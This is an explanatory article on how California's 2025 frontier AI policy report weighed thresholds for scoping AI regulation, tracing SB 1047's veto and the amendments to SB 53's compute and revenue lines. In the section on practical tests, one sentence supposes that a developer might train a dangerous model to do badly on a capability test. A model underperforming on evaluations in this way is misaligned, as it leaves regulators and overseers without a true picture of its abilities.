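# How California's frontier AI policy report weighed thresholds for scoping regulation

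## What is the California report, and why did it take up thresholds?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, is a set of policy principles that a group of academics and policy experts wrote at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. It covers foundation models, which are AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks, and focuses on the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Much of the report deals with transparency and the reporting of harmful incidents. One short chapter considers which developers a law should apply to. Lawmakers usually decide this with a threshold, a number that separates developers who have an obligation from those who don't. A dispute over such numbers had already helped defeat one California bill, and the law that followed the report, SB 53 of September 2025,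 relies on two thresholds.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the failed bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It aimed to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an outside audit every year. The developer could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing such harm.

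Because those duties were so heavy, the definition of a covered model mattered a great deal. The bill's text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a newly trained model to meet two conditions. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer), and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices on the day training began. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) would have become responsible for a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

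Of the two conditions, the number of operations would have been easier to change, because a state agency could have reset it by regulation from 2027. The $100 million figure would have risen with inflation, but only the legislature could have made any other change to it, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he called it "key to the debate" whether a threshold should be based on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill didn't consider whether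 a system was used in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions, or handled sensitive data. A large model would therefore have faced the same strict standards whether its use was trivial or dangerous.

In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener replied that these criticisms faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. That is a fair description of Newsom's message, but both criticisms can be true. If a model's size is a poor indicator of its danger, a threshold based on size will miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones. Newsom's position is weaker in that he rejected this test without proposing another. Instead, he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

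Later documents differ slightly in how they describe SB 1047's thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues mention only the training cost of $100 million and leave out the 10^26 operations. The bill's text gives both conditions, as does the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill.

The shorthand is partly excusable, because the cost condition may have been harder to meet than the operations count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, estimates that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that rate, a developer would have had to reach roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. But Heim and Koessler assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. Above about $2.60 an hour, the operations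 count would have been the harder condition to meet. So it isn't obvious which condition would have determined the bill's coverage in 2024. Over time it would probably have been cost, since Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years. Still, leaving out the operations count makes SB 1047 look like a departure from the other AI rules of its day, although it borrowed its best-known number from them.

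### How the Working Group wrote the report

On the day of the veto, the governor's office named the people who would supply the missing analysis. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They became the co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers, and eighteen other scholars from the same three institutions advised, wrote or edited. All of them contributed as individual scholars, and the report does not commit their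 employers to its conclusions.

In *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, published in December, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2024) promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025, an open round of comments, and a final version for the governor and legislature by the summer. The draft came out on schedule on 18 March 2025. In *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California invited academics, experts and other stakeholders to respond.

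The Working Group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Bommasani and colleagues report that commenters on the thresholds chapter broadly agreed that thresholds must change as the technology does. They disagreed about thresholds based on computing power. Some called these useful and necessary, while conceding significant flaws. Others wanted the Working Group to dismiss them more firmly because they thought computing power was too weak an indicator of risk. The Working Group moved some way toward the critics. It strengthened its case against relying on training compute alone and added material on more efficient algorithms, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and how to handle models built by modifying existing ones.

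The final version was published on 17 June 2025, while Congress was considering a spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented the report as part of the state's response. The report itself is less combative, and Bommasani and colleagues state that they argue neither for nor against any particular legislation. In their chapter on thresholds, they accordingly offer legislators a way to choose a threshold and warn about several kinds, but don't recommend a figure.

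### What a threshold is

The chapter starts from proportionality, the idea that the burden a law places on a company should match the risk the company creates. A two-person startup should not necessarily have to file the same paperwork as a company training the largest models in the world. To treat them differently, a law needs a rule for telling them apart.

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a set value and puts entities above that value under more regulatory scrutiny than those below it. Their example is a threshold of 10^26 operations for training compute. The definition leaves open both what to measure and where to draw the line. These are separate choices, and a legislature can make one well and the other badly.

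Two examples from outside AI show what thresholds are for. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on wages and hours, excludes businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from "enterprise coverage", which spares small firms the cost of certain record-keeping duties. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, treats banks with $250 billion or more in total assets as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely. This threshold mainly directs a regulator's limited attention to the few institutions whose failure could hurt everyone else.

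Neither threshold is exact, and the Working Group argues that no threshold can be. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold sorts everything into two groups. A bank with $249 billion in assets is hardly safer than one with $251 billion, yet the law treats them differently. A threshold of 10^26 operations could likewise separate two AI models whose training compute differed by only one percent.

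A threshold also has to use something people can measure, which often rules out the thing they care about. For example, no one can directly measure the danger a bank poses to the financial system, so the law uses the bank's assets instead. The problem is worse with AI because researchers still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, let alone how to turn the results into a single number. Bommasani and colleagues describe a useful threshold as a pragmatic compromise between the concept that should trigger scrutiny and the measurement available in practice.

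Thresholds can also become outdated. A value that separates frontier models from the rest in one year may no longer do so a few years later. The Working Group therefore wants lawmakers to be able to revise the value and, if necessary, replace the quantity being measured. SB 1047 would have allowed the value of its operations count to be changed by regulation, but would not have allowed a different quantity to be substituted that way.

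These objections apply to every threshold, including ones that have been used for decades, so they are hardly a reason to reject thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Without one, a law would have to apply to everyone equally or let an official decide case by case whom it covers.

### Training compute and the number 10^26

According to Bommasani and colleagues, lawmakers' AI-specific thresholds as of January 2025 relied mostly on training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.

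For the language models at issue here, there is a common rule of thumb for estimating the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that are adjusted during training. Tokens are the pieces of text, whole words or parts of words, that the model learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs for each parameter on each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four more.

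Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.3 trillion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. The token count is realistic: the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its 2024 analysis, cites a leaked and unconfirmed figure of 13 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4. The parameter count is simply a convenient choice. The sum is

6 × (1.3 × 10^12) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26

which puts the model just over the line. With a tenth of the parameters and the same text, the total would be about 10^25. (In some designs only part of the model is active for any one token, and then the formula should count only the active parameters.)

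Performing 10^26 operations would take 20,000 Nvidia A100s, chips widely used for AI training in the early 2020s, about half a year at their rated speed. Each chip is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which Heim and Koessler calculate comes to 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The work would take longer in practice, since chips in a real training run fall short of their rated speed.

This total is easy to confuse with a rate. In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mistakenly describes the 10^26 figure as operations "per second", but it counts all the operations used to train a model. SB 1047 used both kinds of figure, with a 10^26 total for models and rules for computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running continuously, would need about eleven and a half days to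 perform 10^26 operations.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, before California did. It required companies to notify the federal government when they were developing a model above 10^26 operations, report how they protected it from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the Working Group published its draft report. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set a threshold of 10^25. A general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

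In 2024, the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds determined whether a rule applied to any existing model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in June of that year that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. The leading models were therefore around the European threshold but still below the American one. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, and at that pace developers would cover the tenfold gap in about twenty months.

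## How did the report compare the kinds of threshold, and what did it conclude?

Companies that build foundation models differ in their size, their spending, what their models can do and how many people use those models. Bommasani and colleagues group the possible thresholds into four corresponding categories, each with a precedent from another field.

A developer-level threshold uses a property of the company, such as its number of employees. For example, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees, which may have nobody to keep records, from logging work-related injuries and illnesses.

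A cost-level threshold is based on the resources that go into a model, such as computing power, money, data or energy. The precedent is the Clean Air Act. One of its programs requires a permit for any chemical plant that could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The same threshold applies to certain other industries, and the threshold for all other plants is 250 tons. The parallel is loose, because emissions are a plant's output, while training compute is an input to a model. But it shows that a law can set different thresholds for different kinds of facility.

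A model-level threshold uses a property of the model itself, such as its score on a test of how well it finds software vulnerabilities. Federal law takes a similar approach to toys and other products for children aged 12 and under, where laboratories check that no accessible part contains more than 100 parts per million of lead.

An impact-level threshold is based on a model's effects once people use it. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The kind of use matters too, since a model that helps decide who gets a job or a prison sentence may have a large effect even with few users. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 did not take the kind of use into account, and the Working Group added the point after its March draft.

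### Matching the threshold to the aim

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the aim of the law. A legislature that wants to encourage startups might exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If it wants to stop people from misusing a model's dangerous abilities, it might test models for those abilities. If it fears large-scale disruption, it might look at how widely people use a model.

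By this rule, lawmakers should rarely choose training compute as a threshold. Compute measures cost, and Bommasani and colleagues pair cost-level thresholds with only one aim, addressing the concern that the expense of building a model is a barrier to competition. Lawmakers have mostly used compute as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, its risk of misuse, or the harm it might do. Bommasani and colleagues don't rule this out, because the quantity that best fits a law's aim may be impractical to use.

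### Three practical tests

The report singles out three practical considerations. One is determination time, the earliest point at which anyone can know the quantity a threshold measures. A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up a budget, but can't test a model before building it or count its users before releasing it. Determination time limits what a law can require. If a developer learns only after release that a rule applies, it is too late to impose standards for handling the training data.

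Measurability depends on how hard the quantity is to measure and whether experts agree on a method. A measurement is externally verifiable if someone other than the developer can check the result.

Bommasani and colleagues don't apply every test to every kind of threshold. In the table below, the judgments in italics are inferred from their reasoning, and the rest are their own.

| Threshold | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability |
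|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level (head count, revenue) | *Before training* | *Easy for a whole company, harder for its AI work alone* | *Partial, through accounts and payroll records* |
| Cost-level (training compute) | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly authoritative methods, though distillation and synthetic data complicate the count | Possible for those who run or monitor computing facilities |
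| Model-level (risk evaluations) | After development | Experts have not settled which evaluations to trust | Outsiders may be able to repeat the evaluation, *given access to the model* |
| Impact-level (users, kinds of use) | After release | Developers may lack the information, especially for open models | *Poor without some way to monitor the market* |

The quantities closest to the purpose of a safety law are thus the ones that become known last.

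On external verifiability, Bommasani and colleagues cite New York City's experience as a warning. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools each year for racial and gender bias, and to post the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these postings from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 of the required notices to applicants (3%).

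The study can't establish that this is mass disobedience, although it looks like it. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, which can depend on whether the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software, with only one of them falling under the law. A missing audit might mean that an employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who violate the law. Enforcement relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals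 increased risk for employers* (2026).

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a law may fail if each company alone decides whether the law covers it. That lesson applies only partly to training compute, which is a number rather than a judgment about how an office makes decisions. A cloud provider can also see roughly how much computing a customer buys. But if a developer trains in its own data center and publishes no figure, outsiders, like the students in New York, have little way to tell whether the developer is covered.

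Some commenters wanted more tests. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, proposed four in comments they sent to the Working Group in their own names, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). These were how closely a quantity tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily a company can tell whether a rule applies to it, and how well the quantity holds up over time. The final version still has three tests. Leaving out risk matters little, because the rule about matching the aim already covers it, but the report should have included evasion. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts training compute to avoid a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. With a threshold based on test scores, a developer might instead train a dangerous model to do badly on the test.

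### Company size and the startup exception

Bommasani and colleagues call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current AI landscape. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organization can build a highly influential and potentially risky model. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as head count. A threshold based on company size could also bring in a large bank that is only trying out AI, because size is measured across the whole business, not just the part that works on AI.

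The Working Group warns against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, but it also suggests that a law meant to encourage startups could exempt companies by head count or revenue. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the exemption is for a law with a different aim. A legislature could also use compute to select developers and then exempt the small ones. A bank would then stay out of scope unless it trained a very large model. But a small company with a dangerous model would also be exempt, which was the original worry. When lawmakers want both to prevent disasters and to protect startups, matching the threshold to the aim, as the report advises, leaves them with two conflicting thresholds. The Working Group doesn't say which aim should take priority.

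The fact that small teams can build expensive models also supports the opposite policy. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that many proposed thresholds fail to exempt small developers as intended. The firm has money at stake because it invests in AI startups, but its reasoning is sound if the goal is to protect them. However, a small developer's revenue doesn't indicate whether its model is safe.

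### Training compute as a first filter

The Working Group identifies three strengths of training compute as a threshold. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and the companies that operate computing facilities may be able to verify it.

Bommasani and colleagues also list five weaknesses:

- Models that work with different kinds of data, such as text and video, use vastly different amounts of compute.
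- Algorithms improve quickly, so developers need less compute for the same performance and a fixed value goes out of date.
- Compute has limited power to predict risk, because it takes no account of how developers distribute a model or how the economy adopts it.
- Developers are moving compute from training to inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers.
- Distillation and synthetic data (training material that a model generates) complicate the accounting.

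Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations to train a large model, then uses 10^24 to train a small one on the large model's output. The small model's total could include only its own training, or also the operations used to generate that output, or even a share of the large model's training. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests counting synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run.

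Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not rely only on cost-level thresholds such as training compute. If lawmakers use compute at all, it "may function best" as an initial filter, an easy way to find developers who may need closer scrutiny. They still think compute may be the most attractive cost-level threshold, since dataset size and money spent are difficult to compare across developers.

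Heim and Koessler's case for compute, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, also centers on using it as a filter. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold would notify the government and test the model for dangerous abilities. The test results, not the amount of compute, would then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

As the case against compute thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues cite Hooker (2024). In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for and misrepresents the regulations that use them. Yet they also call compute a crude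 proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. The disagreement is largely about how much should depend on a compute threshold. A crude proxy may be good enough for deciding who files paperwork with the government, but it is a poor basis for deciding who may release a model.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend compute and cost thresholds on similar grounds. They argue that if a law only makes developers register their models, the harm from a badly placed threshold is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They would want careful cost-benefit analysis before a law restricted how developers release models.

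That defense works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter caught, but a dangerous model that it missed never reaches those tests. Bommasani and colleagues cite with approval a partial remedy in the AI Act. Besides training compute, the European regulator can consider a model's test results or its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model that falls below all the numerical thresholds.

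### Does training compute still track ability?

The number of dangerous models a filter misses depends on how closely ability follows compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, release date, developer and other model features.

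Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. With the developer and period held constant, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores.

The two results are compatible. The top models' compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, which outweighed everything else. Advances shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.5, so a developer in late 2024 could match an early-2023 model of 10^26 operations with about 1.3 × 10^25. Smaller models improved much faster. The compute major developers needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50. Even within a single company, some models used compute about 41 times as efficiently as others,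 and 186 times as efficiently on a test of difficult mathematics.

A high compute threshold is therefore a good way to find the most capable current models, but a model below it isn't necessarily weak. The mathematics result is worrying because many dangerous abilities are also narrow, although neither test measures danger directly. The study's compute figures also cover only training, not inference.

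Inference compute may be the bigger problem for training-compute thresholds. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a popular hypothesis that a developer can halve training compute and get the same performance by doubling inference compute. If that held across a wide range, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 by using ten times as much compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this trade-off could break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. It also notes that the gains from more inference compute can level off, and that a GPT-4-level model might make little use of 100,000 times as much.

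Arnold and Bernardo point out that, for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training compute tends to do better. This supports using training compute to rank models. It gives less support for a fixed threshold, because extra inference could make a model below the threshold dangerous, even if a larger model would be more dangerous.

Adding inference to the count is hard because the amount depends on how someone uses the model, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better, if imperfect, guide to ability. But a regulator would still have to choose the weights and decide whose use to count. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute-threshold regime attaches any obligation to inference.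 The paper still describes training compute as a useful way to screen models before release.

Training has also changed. Heim and Koessler wanted to ignore fine-tuning, partly because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run and partly because the known scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from compute) didn't cover it. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) has since begun to provide such formulas for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Its predictions held up in a run of 100,000 hours of chip time, but different training methods leveled off at different scores. A regulator could therefore count this compute but would still need to know the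 training method to predict the result.

### Capability tests, impact and revision

Bommasani and colleagues consider risk evaluations and downstream impact promising for safety laws, because such laws are about risk and impact. Neither is ready to serve as a threshold, because experts disagree about which evaluations are trustworthy and developers may not know who uses their models, particularly when anyone can download them.

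For thresholds based on evaluations, the Working Group looks to tests by the American and British government AI institutes and to the safety frameworks in which companies set their own limits on dangerous abilities. It hopes the industry can agree on which risks to track and how to measure them, with outside auditors holding companies to the same standard. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, says that setting such thresholds is challenging and that the understanding of AI risk is "nascent". For thresholds based on impact, the Working Group suggests that governments may need other ways of monitoring the market.

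Arnold and Bernardo wanted the Working Group to go further and recommend pairing compute with capability tests. Compute would be an easy way to filter models, and the tests would make up for its weakness as a measure of risk. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues take the same view in the institute's broader submission, *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*. Arnold and Bernardo also proposed ways to narrow a law without moving its threshold. Lawmakers could exclude some groups, give smaller companies lighter duties, or later exempt a model if months of use had revealed no contribution to the risk in question.

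Their comments also show that much of the analysis was already in the March draft, including the three tests and the idea of combining compute with other measures. The Working Group kept that structure when it strengthened its criticism of compute. But the final chapter doesn't specifically recommend pairing compute with capability tests, and it has no general discussion of tiered duties or exemption procedures.

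The Working Group was firmer on the need to revise thresholds over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, so a threshold designed for a few exceptional models could end up covering dozens. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but Heim and Koessler note a reason to lower it, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

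Arnold and Bernardo think updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI law, and that legislators will probably leave it out unless someone champions it. They cite SB 1047, saying its final draft allowed updates only for inflation, but a state agency could also have changed the operations count from 2027. More usefully, they suggest regular reviews, a named body qualified to carry them out, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that an agency couldn't extend it to ordinary chatbots. The final report calls for mechanisms to update thresholds but doesn't say who should run them or how often.

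## Where did SB 53's 10^26 and $500 million lines come from?

SB 53 took its 10^26 threshold from SB 1047. The $500 million threshold appeared about a week before the legislature's final votes, after negotiations that included the governor's office. The California report had a clearer influence on how the bill's thresholds could change later, although late amendments weakened that part. The bill's scope went through four main versions in 2025:

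| Version | Who had obligations | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Anyone who had trained a foundation model with computing that cost at least $100 million | The legislature |
| 8 July | Anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | The Attorney General, by regulation |
| 17 July | The same developers, but only if they had over $100 million in annual revenue | The Attorney General, by regulation |
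| 5 September | All developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

### From a dollar figure to 10^26

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, lists three rounds of amendments before the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. The Working Group published its final report about three weeks later.

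In the spring, SB 53 was a modest bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The 27 March version defined a "developer" as someone who had trained a foundation model with computing power costing at least $100 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. This definition kept the cost condition from SB 1047 but left out its threshold for the number of computing operations. The Working Group had released its draft report nine days earlier, but Wiener could have taken the $100 million figure directly from SB 1047, his own vetoed bill.

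On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener turned SB 53 into a broader safety bill. It would require "large developers" to publish safety protocols, release a transparency report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The bill defined a large developer as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model using more than 10^26 operations.

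The July version of SB 53 no longer included the $100 million compute cost threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that covered only models costing at least $100 million to train. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still criticized SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" in a letter to the Assembly about the July amendments.

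The 10^26 threshold very likely came from SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July that it matched one of that bill's thresholds, and Wiener made the same connection in September. The Working Group had used 10^26 only as an example of a threshold.

The report might help explain why Wiener replaced the dollar threshold with one measured in computing operations. In it, Bommasani and colleagues leaned toward compute over money spent as a cost-level threshold. The committee quoted that passage in its analysis, but neither the committee nor Wiener gave it as the reason for the switch. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, the new threshold was somewhat cheaper to reach than the old one.

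The 8 July text also included a finding that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". Wiener therefore used compute to identify rich companies as well as advanced models. In the report's terms, a cost-level threshold served the purpose of a developer-level one.

### The Attorney General's instructions

Under the July text, the Attorney General could adopt a new definition of "large developer" by 1 January 2027 and update it every year after that. If the Attorney General did nothing, the 10^26 threshold would stay in force. Three of the factors the Attorney General had to consider closely follow the report's practical tests:

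| Test in the report | Factor in the July bill |
|---|---|
| Determination time | Whether a person can tell, before training or releasing a model, that the rules will apply, with earlier answers preferred |
| Measurability | How complex it is to determine who is covered, with simpler answers preferred |
| External verifiability | External verifiability, with a preference for definitions that outsiders can check |

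The factors appear in the same order as the tests, and the third has the same name. The second matches less closely, because a definition can be simple to apply even when experts disagree about the measurement behind it. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, confirmed the link in a letter that the committee printed, describing the Attorney General as "considering the same factors described in the report". Wiener also credited the report with the idea that the bill's scope should be adjustable. That idea is the report's best-documented influence on the bill's thresholds, though it could have come from the March draft.

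Wiener left out the report's main advice, which was to choose a threshold that fits the aim of the law. The Attorney General also had to consider thresholds used elsewhere and the views of interested groups, but was not required to consider how well a quantity tracks risk. The bill was already aimed at "well-resourced large developers at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

That phrase limited the Attorney General's power considerably. The committee thought a new definition could use a model's capabilities or a developer's finances instead of compute. But if the Attorney General had found that a small company, or one well behind the frontier, might cause a catastrophe, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law to cover the company. The bill therefore let the state study the smaller models that had worried Newsom, but not act on them quickly.

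### The first revenue threshold

The Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on 16 July. In its analysis, the committee quoted the report's conclusion that training compute may work best as an initial filter. It then said that "in response to these concerns" Wiener had agreed that a large developer would also need more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

This doesn't answer the concerns the committee had quoted. A filter is useful if someone then looks more closely at what it catches, but a regulator can't learn anything about a model from its developer's revenue. The new condition could only exempt companies that the compute threshold had caught, so the law would still miss a dangerous model below that threshold.

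The committee's more convincing reason was to avoid burdening startups. The report allows for startup exemptions but warns that developer-level thresholds can miss small companies with risky models. The committee directed readers to the report's pages on thresholds but never mentioned that warning. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had raised the same problem in a letter printed in the same document, citing DeepSeek and urging Wiener to focus on "model risk, not developer size".

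The committee took the $100 million figure from a proposal that Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would cover, had published on 7 July. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* recommends limiting transparency rules to the largest developers of the most capable models. It would identify those models by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, annual revenue and research spending. For the exemption of smaller developers, Anthropic offered two examples that it had discussed internally:

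- annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or
- research and development or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year.

Anthropic presented its revenue and spending thresholds as examples and asked startups for their views. The committee made the revenue threshold a firm condition and dropped the spending threshold. A company that spends heavily on AI before it has much to sell could therefore exceed Anthropic's spending threshold but fall below the bill's revenue threshold.

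Anthropic has kept the spending alternative. Its June 2026 framework recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). Counting only revenue from AI also addresses the Working Group's objection about large companies that are merely trying out AI.

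In the July amendments, Wiener also removed the finding that 10^26 captured only wealthy developers, which the bill no longer needed once it had a separate revenue condition. He specified that the operations count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. This settled one of the accounting questions the report had raised, though not in the way Heim and Koessler preferred.

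Capability tests also entered the bill at this point, but they did not determine which developers it covered. The committee cited two examples from the report. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Wiener agreed that large developers should have to disclose such thresholds, say whether a model had reached them, and explain what they did about it. This is closer to the report's idea of a filter than the revenue condition is, because the compute threshold determines which developers must then examine their models, although each company chooses its own capability thresholds.

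### The September amendments

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September, raising the revenue threshold to $500 million and using it to divide developers into two tiers. The amendments also took away the Attorney General's power to change the definitions and asked the California Department of Technology to advise the legislature instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of changes made "to address opposition concerns" included the higher revenue threshold, the loss of the Attorney General's power, the removal of independent audits, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

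Some of these changes match what opponents had requested. In their July letter, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might work better, but they did not endorse one. The Department of Technology's yearly advice is similar because it leaves the decision with the legislature.

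The trade groups had also complained that the bill covered too many models. Under the July text, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations had to say which of its other foundation models were excluded from its safety protocol and explain why. The September version limited most duties to models that themselves exceeded the threshold.

The rise to $500 million is harder to trace to the opposition. In July, the Chamber of Progress had complained about the burden on startups and smaller companies, which a higher threshold does reduce. But neither it nor the Chamber of Commerce asked for a higher threshold in the letters the committee printed. Both wanted the bill's scope to depend on what models could do. The amendment was supposed to satisfy the opposition, but in September the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected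 to the focus on company size. This time they quoted at length the warning about developer-level thresholds in the report by the governor's own experts.

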